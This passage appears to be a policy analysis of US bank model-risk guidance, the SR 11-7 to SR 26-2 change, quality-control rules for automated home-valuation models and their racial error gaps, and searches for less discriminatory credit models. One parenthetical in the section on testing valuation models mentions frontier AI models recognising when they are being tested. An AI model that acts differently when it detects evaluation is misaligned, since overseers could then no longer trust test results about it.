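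For example, suppose a bank has $100 million in bonds, $90 million in deposits and $10 million in capital. The bonds lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs the bank $10 million. But the bank gains on its deposits, because it keeps paying the old, low rates on them. If the model assumes that deposits stay for two years on average, this gain is worth about $3.6 million (90 × 2 × 0.02), and the net loss is $6.4 million, or 64% of the bank's capital. If it assumes four years, the gain doubles to $7.2 million and the net loss falls to 28% of capital. If the bank's limit for this loss is 30%, it would breach the limit under the first assumption but not the second, even with the same bonds and depositors.

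The Federal Reserve's review found that Silicon Valley Bank had poor support for its new assumption. Its deposits had grown quickly, so it had little history to draw on, and rising rates tend to make depositors move their money sooner. The change made the risk look smaller without reducing it. SR 11-7 called for a new validation after a material change to a model, and a validator could have raised these objections from the bank's own records. Examiners can give such guidance force only by insisting that banks follow it, and the review also blamed the Federal Reserve's supervisors for being too slow to make the bank correct weaknesses they had found.

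Two famous failures cannot show how often validation fails, and a count of the models that validators reject or restrict could also mislead. It would include JPMorgan's model as "approved with conditions", which looks like effective challenge. A useful count would also record whether and when the bank met the conditions. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to document validation results, problems with models and how they were resolved, so a bank that followed the guidance should have the records needed for this count.

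### A sound model can harm customers

In both cases the bank was risking its own money, so it had good reason to want an accurate model. That incentive does not reliably protect the bank's customers. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to assess model risk objectively because it is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". The harms they listed were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Under this approach, harm to a borrower counts only if it also harms the bank, for instance through a lawsuit.

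Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and the bank rejects everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%. The model predicts a 5% risk for 9,000 of them. The bank lends to them and 450 default, as predicted. The other 1,000 have short credit histories, and the model predicts that 12% of them would default, when the true figure is 6%. The bank rejects them all and never learns that 940 would have repaid. The back-test covers only people who received loans, so it finds no error and the model passes.

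A determined validator could find this error by checking how the rejected applicants repaid other lenders, and SR 11-7 mentions credit bureau data as a possible benchmark. The bank would gain from the correction, because it is turning away profitable customers. But some harms involve no error. A model may accurately predict which customers will run up late fees, and the bank may use it to decide who receives offers for its most expensive credit card. Better accuracy makes that model more harmful, and a validator who tests whether it performs as intended will approve it. Lenders do check for one kind of harm, discrimination, but usually through separate fair lending teams.

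The current guidance, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and defines model risk more narrowly. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC changed this to "adverse financial consequences" and dropped the reference to reputation. Reputational risk had been one ground on which an examiner could treat harm to customers as a problem for the bank, but the Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that its examination programmes would no longer consider it.

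SR 26-2 does not specify whose finances count, but the way it ranks models suggests the bank's do. Under its criteria, a model deserves closer attention if it affects a large portfolio or important business decisions, or if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A model for a small loan product could rank low on all of these and still seriously harm a few thousand borrowers.

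The new wording probably changes less than it seems, since SR 11-7 never told validators to test for harm to customers either. The OCC's other withdrawals may matter as much. They include its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix covering both compliance issues and the bank's own safety. Banks must still obey consumer and anti-discrimination law, but examiners have one less document specifically about credit scores.

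### What else changed in 2026

SR 26-2 applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also cover smaller banks that use many complex models or do business that community banks traditionally do not. The 2011 text set no minimum size and told banks to fit their practices to their size and use of models, although Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion.

The biggest change is in enforcement. The agencies state that a bank's failure to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an important model that nobody has validated can therefore still object, but has to argue that the bank is operating unsafely or breaking a law. Previously, the examiner only had to point out that the bank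 had departed from the guidance.

Both versions allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In 2011 the regulators accepted this when validation was not feasible, for example because the bank had too little data. They wanted the bank to record the gap, tell senior management and put other controls in place. In SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve accepts "an urgent business need" as a reason, though the bank should still inform the people concerned and consider limits on use or closer monitoring. This test is much easier to meet, because the people who want to launch a model will nearly always think the need is urgent, as JPMorgan's investment office did in January 2012.

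The agencies removed much of the old detail, including the goal of a yearly review and the discussion of back-testing VaR. They once wrote that banks should keep a model inventory, but now describe it as common industry practice. They kept the idea of effective challenge, but they now say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. That is true, but an examiner can verify separate reporting lines in an afternoon and cannot verify rigour that quickly.

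The new definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, which SR 11-7 had singled out as particularly prone to model risk. The definition would still cover JPMorgan's VaR model because it applied statistical theory to estimate losses, although the model's mistake was a simple division.

### The regulators' reasons and the critics' reply

In its press release, the OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and focus examinations on the greatest risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, was more critical of past practice. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) told a meeting of regulators and firms that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She wants supervisors to prioritize the problems that cause banks to fail.

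Banks agreed. The head of the American Bankers Association said the old guidance had created a great deal of uncertainty about AI and made it harder for banks to innovate (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The complaint about overreach has some support. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had thought it did.

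The complaint is a good reason to relieve small banks and to stop treating guidance as a checklist, but a weaker reason to rule out criticizing the largest banks for ignoring the guidance altogether. Bowman's priority also overlooks harm to customers. Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model would count as a cause of failure on any reading, but a loan model that rejects creditworthy people will almost never cause a bank to fail.

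Critics have focused on the effects inside banks. The presenters of a programme on Compliance Podcast Network argued that compliance staff and internal auditors will have less leverage to insist on prudent controls, because management now decides which models matter and how closely to oversee them. They also contrasted the 12 pages of the new document with 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance. SR 11-7 was only 21 pages, so the 109 presumably include other material, such as the OCC's handbook for examiners, which it also withdrew. Their point about leverage is more persuasive than the page count. Black and colleagues found that lenders test for discrimination largely because examiners will ask about it, and validators lose a similar argument when they can no longer warn that an examiner may criticise the bank.

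The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and escalate that criticism. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies left both out because the technologies are new and changing fast. Other machine-learning models, such as credit-scoring models that predict default, remain covered. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for anything outside the guidance.

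The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules suited large language models badly but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. It argues that weak model oversight contributed to the 2008 financial crisis and that agents add another difficulty, because one agent's mistaken output becomes the next one's input. That difficulty is real but not entirely new, since SR 11-7 already called for banks to test how one model's results affect other models that rely on them, and SR 26-2 still calls for assessing models in combination.

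Other commentators thought banks and examiners could manage with what they had. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still have to face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. By September, Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, was pointing to tools examiners could already use.

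The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", following an executive order that renamed it. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to pay more attention where a system's failure or misuse would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff draft documents. More consequential uses may call for more independent validation.

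This framework is broader than SR 26-2 in one respect. Its suggested factors for classifying a use of AI include the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner could therefore ask how a generative AI system affects loan applicants, even if the bank stands to lose nothing. But the framework sets no enforceable standards and guides only the OCC's examiners.

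## Home-valuation models and a duty to have controls

SR 11-7 and its successor SR 26-2 are only guidance, but since October 2025 US mortgage lenders have had a legal duty to keep quality controls over the software they use to value homes. The agencies that wrote the rule did not say how accurate the software must be, or what a lender must do if it is less accurate in Black neighbourhoods.

### What the models do

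An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates what a home would sell for, often with a confidence score. It typically uses recent sales nearby, public records such as tax assessments, and the home's location, size and age. An AVM is faster and cheaper than an appraiser, but usually has little information about the condition of the roof or kitchen.

The home is the lender's security if the borrower stops paying, so an estimate that is too high exposes the lender to a loss. An estimate that is too low can lead the lender to refuse the loan or charge more for it. Lenders use automated valuation models (AVMs) to decide whether to lend, whether to change the terms of an existing mortgage, and whether to cut a home equity line of credit, which lets owners borrow against their home as they need the money.

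Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities, also use their own AVMs to help decide whether a loan needs an appraisal. The lender submits the contract price or, for a refinancing, its own estimate of the home's value. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac may then waive the appraisal if it judges the figure acceptable using its models. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that two lenders, AnnieMac and Lower, were relying on such waivers in case a new appraisal format, mandatory from 2 November, left too few appraisers.

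### Who must have controls

Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Six federal agencies proposed it in 2023 and published the final text, with their reasons, in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Lenders and firms that issue mortgage-backed securities must maintain policies, practices, procedures and control systems to ensure that their AVMs meet quality standards designed to:

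- give lenders good reason to trust the estimates;
- stop anyone from manipulating the data;
- keep out conflicts of interest as far as possible;
- have random samples tested and reviewed;
- comply with whatever discrimination laws apply.

Congress wrote the first four, and the agencies added the fifth.

The rule covers AVMs that value a borrower's main home, including a manufactured home, for a decision about a mortgage or certain decisions about securities. It does not apply when a lender uses an AVM only to monitor existing loans or review a completed valuation, or when a licensed appraiser consults one. It also does not apply directly to the vendors that build most of the models. As with New York's hiring law, the firm that uses the software is responsible for it, even if the firm cannot see how it works. For appraisal waivers, however, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must control their own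 AVMs instead of the lender. Many commenters had objected that lenders could not control these AVMs because the two companies keep their data and testing secret.

The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) and the official listing, FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). (The Federal Housing Finance Agency, or FHFA, regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.) The rule's text appears unchanged since then, but the law and guidance around it have changed. The fifth duty refers to "applicable" discrimination laws, so it became narrower in July 2026 if the CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B survives in court. The Fair Housing Act, which the agencies also cited, still covers home valuations. In 2024 the agencies also told lenders to look to SR 11-7 for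 the details of testing, and SR 26-2 has much less detail.

### What the agencies left open

A lender has to test its AVM, but the agencies did not specify a measure of error. Suppose the median error is 8% in majority-Black neighbourhoods, where a typical home sells for $150,000, and 5% in majority-white ones, where it sells for $400,000. The model looks worse for majority-Black neighbourhoods in percentages but better in dollars, because a typical error there is $12,000, compared with $20,000 in majority-white ones. Percentages make more sense, since lenders set their terms largely by the ratio of the loan to the home's value, but the text does not rule out dollars. Both measures also ignore whether a valuation is too high or too low. A model that undervalues every home in a neighbourhood by 8% has the same median error as one that overvalues half the homes by 8% and undervalues the rest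 by 8%.

The agencies also set no limit on error and specify no comparison group. A lender could compare its model's errors in Black neighbourhoods with those in white ones, in the whole county, or only in places where homes are of similar age and price. A lender that finds a bad result does not have to publish it, repair the model or switch to another, though an examiner could still find its controls inadequate. A lender with no controls at all is breaking the rule, but it is much less clear whether a lender that tests its model, records a large gap and keeps using it is doing so.

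The agencies argued that AVMs are changing so quickly that detailed standards would soon be out of date. They also said that lenders differ in size and risk, that flexibility keeps costs down, and that many lenders already had suitable controls. Most of the roughly 50 commenters agreed. One noted that experts disagree on how to test an AVM for discrimination, and another noted that methods of finding less discriminatory alternatives are still developing.

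These are good reasons against writing a single error limit into law, but weaker reasons against requiring each lender to choose a measure and a limit before testing and to record what it will do if the model exceeds the limit. A lender could update those choices as the technology changed, and an examiner would have something definite to check.

A minority of commenters wanted more detail. One suggested that community banks might prefer clear instructions, and another that borrowers deserve the same protection from a small lender as from a large one. Several called for an independent non-profit organisation to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias. The agencies replied that lenders could use such a body, but did not create one.

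Other commenters opposed the fifth duty, saying that it duplicated existing law, that documented cases of biased AVMs were uncommon, and that lenders could not examine a vendor's secret model. The last objection is the strongest, particularly for small lenders. The CFPB conceded that a lender with few valuations may be unable to detect discrimination. It suggested that such a lender could control how its staff use the estimates and choose a vendor that takes discrimination into account. A small lender can therefore have respectable controls without measuring whether its AVM is less accurate for Black homeowners. The agencies said that lenders should not rely solely on a vendor's assurances, but need not do their own testing if they have suitable ways of judging the vendor's testing.

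The CFPB also seems to have expected more paperwork than measurement, judging by its cost estimate. It estimated that a small lender would spend 194 hours in the first year: 69 verifying compliance, 65 writing policies and setting up controls, and 60 on training. Most of the cost was for legal services. The estimate included nothing for statisticians because the CFPB expected vendors to help with the statistics. One commenter thought a rigorous statistical approach would take 100 to 400 hours a year.

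Examiners had rarely criticised AVM controls before the rule. The FDIC searched nearly 22,000 of its examination reports from June 2011 to June 2021 and found 44, or 0.2%, that flagged a bank's use or management of AVMs. It took this as a sign that practices were satisfactory or that banks were not using AVMs. But FDIC experts believed that at most about 10% of its banks used AVMs for the decisions the rule covers. If about 10% of the reports concerned those banks, the rate among them was about 2%. The FDIC had never issued guidance on discrimination in AVMs, so even this low rate shows little about whether the models were fair.

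### When the model has already seen the price

The obvious way to test an AVM is to compare its estimates with sale prices, but this is misleading if the model already had the sale price or a good clue to it. The asking price is a very good one, because sellers and their agents set it after seeing the home and many homes sell for close to it. A model that moves its estimate towards the asking price will do well in the test even if it is poor at valuing homes that are not for sale.

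Suppose an AVM values five homes before they go on the market. Once each home is listed, the model averages its first estimate with the asking price.

| Sale price | Estimate before listing | Error | Asking price | Estimate after listing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $184,000 | −8% | $204,000 | $194,000 | −3% |
| $250,000 | $265,000 | +6% | $255,000 | $260,000 | +4% |
| $300,000 | $288,000 | −4% | $297,000 | $292,500 | −2.5% |
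| $400,000 | $440,000 | +10% | $412,000 | $426,000 | +6.5% |
| $500,000 | $485,000 | −3% | $500,000 | $492,500 | −1.5% |

The median absolute error is 6% before a home is listed and 3% afterwards. The 3% figure does not show how accurate the model will be when an owner refinances, because there is no asking price to use. Even for a purchase, the lender wants an independent check on the price the buyer has agreed to pay, and a model that relies on the asking price will tend to confirm that price.

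The same effect can hide a racial gap. If the model in the earlier example averaged its estimates with asking prices that matched the sale prices exactly, its median errors would fall from 8% and 5% to 4% and 2.5%. The gap would halve, but the model would be no fairer to owners whose homes were not for sale.

Testers can prevent this by fixing the date of the estimate. They collect and store estimates for a large number of homes before anyone knows which ones will be listed. When some of those homes sell, the testers compare each price with the last estimate made before the listing. Developers can do something similar with old data by training the model on sales before a certain date, testing it on later ones, and removing asking prices from the inputs. Dividing past sales at random into training and test sets does not solve the problem if the asking price remains among the inputs. (Evaluators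 of frontier AI have a related difficulty with models that recognise tests.)

Zillow's Zestimate, a free online estimate of a home's value, has a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for other homes, according to AI Home Building, a website about technology in home building. On a $400,000 home, those errors are about $7,300 and $28,000. Asking prices probably explain much of the gap, but listings also provide more recent information about a home's features.

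A commenter on the federal rule asked for guidance on how to test AVMs and whether the models should use pricing information. The agencies issued no new guidance with the rule, so a lender may not realise that a vendor's impressive test result comes from homes that were already listed.

### Errors in Black and white neighbourhoods

An AVM can have a disparate impact even if it has no data on the race of a home's owner. Vendors often point out that it has none, which makes deliberate bias less likely. In late 2020, researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, found that AVM errors were larger relative to the sale price in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones, according to The MReport. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) attributed the difference to consistently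 lower sale prices in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

Even if the gap is an artefact of division, it still affects borrowers. Suppose one owner wants to borrow $120,000 against a home worth $150,000, and another wants $320,000 against a home worth $400,000. Both loans are 80% of the home's value. If an AVM undervalues each home by $12,000, the first loan appears to be 87% of the home's value and the second only 82%, so the owner of the cheaper home is more likely to be offered worse terms or refused.

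In *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, the same researchers, Zhu, Neal and Young, later added data on the condition of homes and used more sophisticated machine learning. They found that both helped them measure the errors and identify their causes more accurately. Condition matters because two houses that look identical in public records can sell for very different prices if one needs a new roof.

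Veros, which sells AVMs, reached the opposite conclusion about its own product in 2022. It compared the racial make-up of neighbourhoods with the number of homes its model had overvalued or undervalued by more than 15%, and reported no evidence of racial bias (GlobeSt's *Veros Claims No Evidence of Racial Bias in Its AVM*, 2022). It also examined the median error against purchase prices, where the estimates for areas with mainly Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were 0.01 percentage points or less and statistically insignificant (National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*).

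Veros had a commercial interest in a favourable result, but the result may still be right, and its model may well be better than the ones the Urban Institute studied. The choice of comparison may also explain part of the disagreement. Veros adjusted for housing characteristics such as the median age of homes, the number of rooms and the share of homes sold. If old houses are harder to value and Black neighbourhoods have more of them, an analyst who adjusts for age could find no racial gap even though Black owners receive less accurate estimates. The adjustment helps explain why a gap exists, but a reviewer who wants to know whom the model harms should look at the unadjusted figures first. The federal rule allows either approach.

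Both groups judged the models against sale prices, which may reflect discrimination. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* defends an estimate that homes in Black neighbourhoods are worth 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. Critics reduced the figure to 16% by grouping neighbourhoods by income, and to 9% by also changing most of the other variables. Brookings replies that their method leaves out poor Black neighbourhoods and rich white ones. If the 23% estimate is right, a home that would otherwise sell for $300,000 sells for $231,000, and an AVM that predicts $231,000 has no error. The lender needs that lower figure because it is what the home would sell for in a foreclosure. A test against sale prices can therefore show whether the model predicts the market equally well everywhere, but not whether the market is fair.

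No vendor or lender is known to have changed an AVM because of this research. Veros found nothing to fix, and the Urban Institute has no power over anyone's model. A vendor could have fixed its model without announcing it, since outsiders cannot inspect most of these models. A lender that found a problem could switch to another AVM instead of waiting for its vendor, because existing platforms offer several AVMs with rules for choosing among them.

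Outside researchers need data to make such comparisons themselves. One commenter on the federal rule asked the agencies to release loan-level appraisal records so that people could evaluate AVMs and look for less discriminatory alternatives. Goldstein and Squires (2026) write in *Fair housing advocacy* that the Trump administration has since repealed requirements to collect appraisal data, though they see a new housing law, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, as an opportunity to start again.

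## How less harmful alternatives are searched for

A lender that finds a racial gap in its credit model or AVM needs to know whether another model would do the same job with a smaller gap. Often one would, because developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

### Equal accuracy, different approval rates

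Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply to a bank for loans of the same size, and 400 of the white applicants and 350 of the Black applicants would repay. The bank can choose between two models.

| | Model A, white | Model A, Black | Model B, white | Model B, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 360 | 270 | 335 | 295 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Rejected, would repay | 40 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
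| Rejected, would default | 40 | 130 | 65 | 105 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 58% | 74% | 68% |

Models A and B each make 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so both are 80% accurate. Each approves 710 people, 80 of whom default, so the bank makes the same profit with either model. But the impact ratio is 0.69 under model A and 0.92 under model B, because model A turns away more Black applicants who would have repaid and lends to more white applicants who default.

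Even without trying to, a firm can get a model with similar accuracy but a different disparate impact by repeating the same training procedure with a different random seed, which sets the random choices in training (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one almost always exists. They add that developers are unlikely to find it by accident, because every choice of data, inputs and settings rules out models that nobody then tests. However, they claim only that such a model exists, and the improvement may be too small to matter.

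A lender may reply that its gap is unavoidable because the groups repay at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when that is true. They score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves, minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how much defaults cost the lender. If group 1 repays more often than group 2, some rule with equal approval rates can match the lender's model as long as that model scores no higher than

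*U\** = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the groups' repayment rates. In the example, with λ = 1, *U\** is about 0.93. A perfect model would approve 80% of white and 70% of Black applicants, and the cheapest way to close that gap is to reject 50 of the 750 good borrowers. Model A scores only 0.52 (630/750 − 80/250), so different repayment rates do not force the bank to accept its gap. Laufer and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to build the matching rule, since it relies on knowing who will repay. The bank loses a general excuse but still has to search.

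### Where the search fits in the law

US courts generally decide disparate impact cases in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less disparate impact.

In the example, a rejected Black applicant could point to the ratio of 0.69, and the bank could answer that model A predicts default. The applicant would then have to produce something like model B, usually without the bank's data or staff.

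*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the muddled history of the third step. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Some lower courts then required employers to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the complaining party's task, and in 1989 it made that task harder. In 1991 Congress restored the law on alternatives as it stood the day before the 1989 decision, without specifying what that law was. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 called for employers to look for alternatives themselves when validating a test.

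Courts have done little to clarify this. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) notes that fair lending cases rarely reach the third step, and that regulators usually settle before anyone examines it closely. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some formulations call for an "equally effective" alternative and others for one that is "approximately equally effective". *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) adds that in employment cases, the defendant must have been able to find the alternative without undue hardship.

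Black, Koepke and colleagues want the law to make firms search for less harmful alternatives before they deploy a model, because developers already test many versions and have the data. This is a good practical argument, but they acknowledge that it goes beyond what courts have decided, and the 2026 change to Regulation B moves credit law in the opposite direction.

### Ways to search

Many lenders search for a less harmful alternative after a test has shown a disparate impact, as Black and colleagues found in their interviews. The traditional method is to remove inputs. The developer ranks the inputs by how much each contributes to the disparity, removes one, retrains the model, and measures the disparity and accuracy again. If the disparity shrinks and the accuracy holds, the input stays out. Otherwise the developer puts it back and tries the next one. This is manageable for a model with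 a dozen inputs, but a machine-learning model may have hundreds that overlap. If the developer removes a record of late card payments, the model may recover much of the same information from balances and credit limits.

With reweighting, the developer keeps every input but gives some past borrowers more weight in training, so that the model fits them better.

Developers can also train many candidate models with different combinations of inputs and settings, such as the number of decision trees. They discard the candidates that are not accurate enough, then pick the remaining one with the smallest gap between groups. The training needs no data on race, because a separate compliance team can compare the finished candidates. Lenders care about this separation because using race to build a model could itself invite a claim of disparate treatment, even if the aim is to narrow a gap.

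Joint optimisation trains the model to minimise its prediction error plus *w* times the gap, where the developer chooses *w*. Setting *w* to zero gives ordinary training, which minimises the error alone. Raising *w* usually narrows the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The developer can repeat the training with different values of *w* and choose among the resulting models.

In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains two models against each other. One predicts default, and the other, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's predictions. Training rewards the first model for predicting default well and penalises it when the adversary is correct, until the first model's predictions reveal little about anyone's group. The developer can then discard the adversary, so the finished model does not need an applicant's race as an input.

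### FinRegLab's comparison

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, compared these methods on real credit records. Blattner and Spiess led the study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), which covered tools from seven technology companies. They used credit bureau data on people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012, with 312,715 records for training and 337,737 for testing, each with 652 inputs. About 15% of the people with a known outcome defaulted within two years. The researchers estimated race and ethnicity from names and locations.

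*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a short paper from the same project, describes how participants looked for alternatives. Two recommended dropping the inputs most closely related to the gap, and one recommended reweighting. Three methods were more automated: joint optimisation, joint optimisation with adversarial debiasing, and a search over combinations of inputs and settings. The team measured each alternative's impact ratio and AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults.

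Dropping a few inputs did not significantly improve fairness and made predictions significantly worse. The automated methods produced sets of alternative models that reduced the gap with much less loss of accuracy, and they also worked on a second test set with a different mix of applicants. No automated method was best for every type of model and every measure of fairness, according to FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results*. A lender that only tries dropping inputs may therefore conclude in good faith that it has no alternative when a better search would have found one. That conclusion would satisfy a rule that requires a search but doesn't specify its quality.

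The comparison has limits. The models were less refined than those lenders use, which may have left more room for improvement. The credit bureau also hid the names of some inputs, which put people who would normally use their judgement to decide what to drop at a disadvantage. And 38% of the applicants had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had rejected them, so nobody could check the models' predictions for them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists when outcomes are missing in this way.

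### How long to keep looking

More recently, researchers have tested the easiest kind of search, which is to retrain the same type of model many times and keep the best version. Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of several models on public data. They repeatedly drew up to 100 of these, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On census income data, this reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by one point or less for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more accurate. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it.

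Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule in answer to critics who object that a firm could go on searching forever. If training another model costs *c*, and the firm values each unit of reduction in the gap at *b*, it can stop when the expected reduction from one more model is no more than *c*/*b*. For example, a firm that pays $500 per model and values each percentage point at $50,000 can stop when the next model is expected to reduce the gap by 0.01 percentage points or less. The firm cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper bound that is very likely to hold, and the firm can show this bound to a court or a compliance team.

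On public credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were already tiny after fewer than ten. The complaint that the search would be endless is therefore unconvincing for this kind of retraining. But the rule lets a firm that sets a low value for *b* stop almost immediately and still get its certificate. The certificate also covers only one training procedure, so it does not show what other inputs or better data would have achieved.

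### Proving that no better model exists

An ordinary search may find nothing because no alternative exists or because the search was poor. Gillis and colleagues' method can tell which is true for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone above a cut-off. An optimisation program looks for the weights that give the smallest gap. The resulting model must not reject a larger share of good borrowers than the baseline model, or approve a larger share of bad ones. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would count a default and a missed customer equally, although a lender loses more from a default.

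The program rules out whole groups of possible weights at a time. It tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear model can achieve. When the two meet, it has proved that its model is the best possible on that data. In 18 audits, covering three public datasets, two kinds of baseline model and three lending situations, it reached this proof 14 times, often within minutes.

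On new data, the method reduced the gap in 15 of the 18 audits. In one, which compared people with short and longer credit files, the gap in how often the model rejected good borrowers fell from 10.2% to 2.3%. But the two error rates that the method was supposed to hold steady often got worse, and both stayed at or below the baseline's in only two audits. A bank would have good reason to reject the alternative from one audit of the German data, which cover just 1,000 people. It approved 62% of applicants who would default, compared with 34% for the original model.

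A proof that no better model exists applies only to linear models with the same inputs and data. For models in general, Laufer and colleagues proved that finding a better one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. They also showed that a firm with full information about the applicants can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires an alternative to be meaningfully better, a near-perfect search is enough, which would weaken a firm's defence that the problem is too hard.

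### Gains that vanish, and d-hacking

Developers can always find a model that looks good on data they have already seen. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves everyone in the old data who is known to have repaid, and everyone in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no gap between groups on the second, but it is useless. Developers normally guard against this by testing on data set aside for the purpose. In a lawsuit, however, both sides may already have seen all the data, so Laufer and colleagues want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. A simple model usually deserves more trust on this point than a complex one.

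A firm can also exploit chance. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the title term for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, deliberately or by accident. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, which they split into training and test sets in ten ways. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had an average gap of 20% between men's and women's approval rates, about twice that of the other types. On its most favourable split, the gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that test could make the type of model with the largest average gap look like the fairest.

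Moving a model to a new population can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained models in one area of Boston and tested them in another. For logistic regression, the gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%, while accuracy improved from 82% to 92%. A validator who monitored only accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

A firm can also make a model look fairer by choosing which measure to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes firms running many fairness tests and reporting only the favourable ones. In the example at the start of this section, model A makes 100 mistakes among 500 white applicants and 100 among 500 Black applicants, so the bank could truthfully advertise that the model is equally accurate for both groups without mentioning the impact ratio of 0.69. According to *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), generative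 AI is especially open to d-hacking because simple tests often fail to reflect how such systems behave in use.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. This would make selective reporting easier to detect if someone outside the development team checks the records.

### What the submitted model cannot show

A validator who receives only model A can measure its accuracy and impact ratio, but neither figure depends on whether model B was possible. Even a perfect review of the code would not show whether 0.69 was the best the bank could do. New York's hiring auditors face the same limit because the law requires them only to calculate ratios for the tool in use.

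To search for less harmful alternatives, a reviewer needs data on applicants, including their outcomes and group membership, and the time and authority to train other models. Gillis and colleagues' method requires such data and the baseline model's overall error rates, but not the model itself. A firm could therefore keep its model a trade secret and still allow a serious search, but sharing the model without the data would not be enough.

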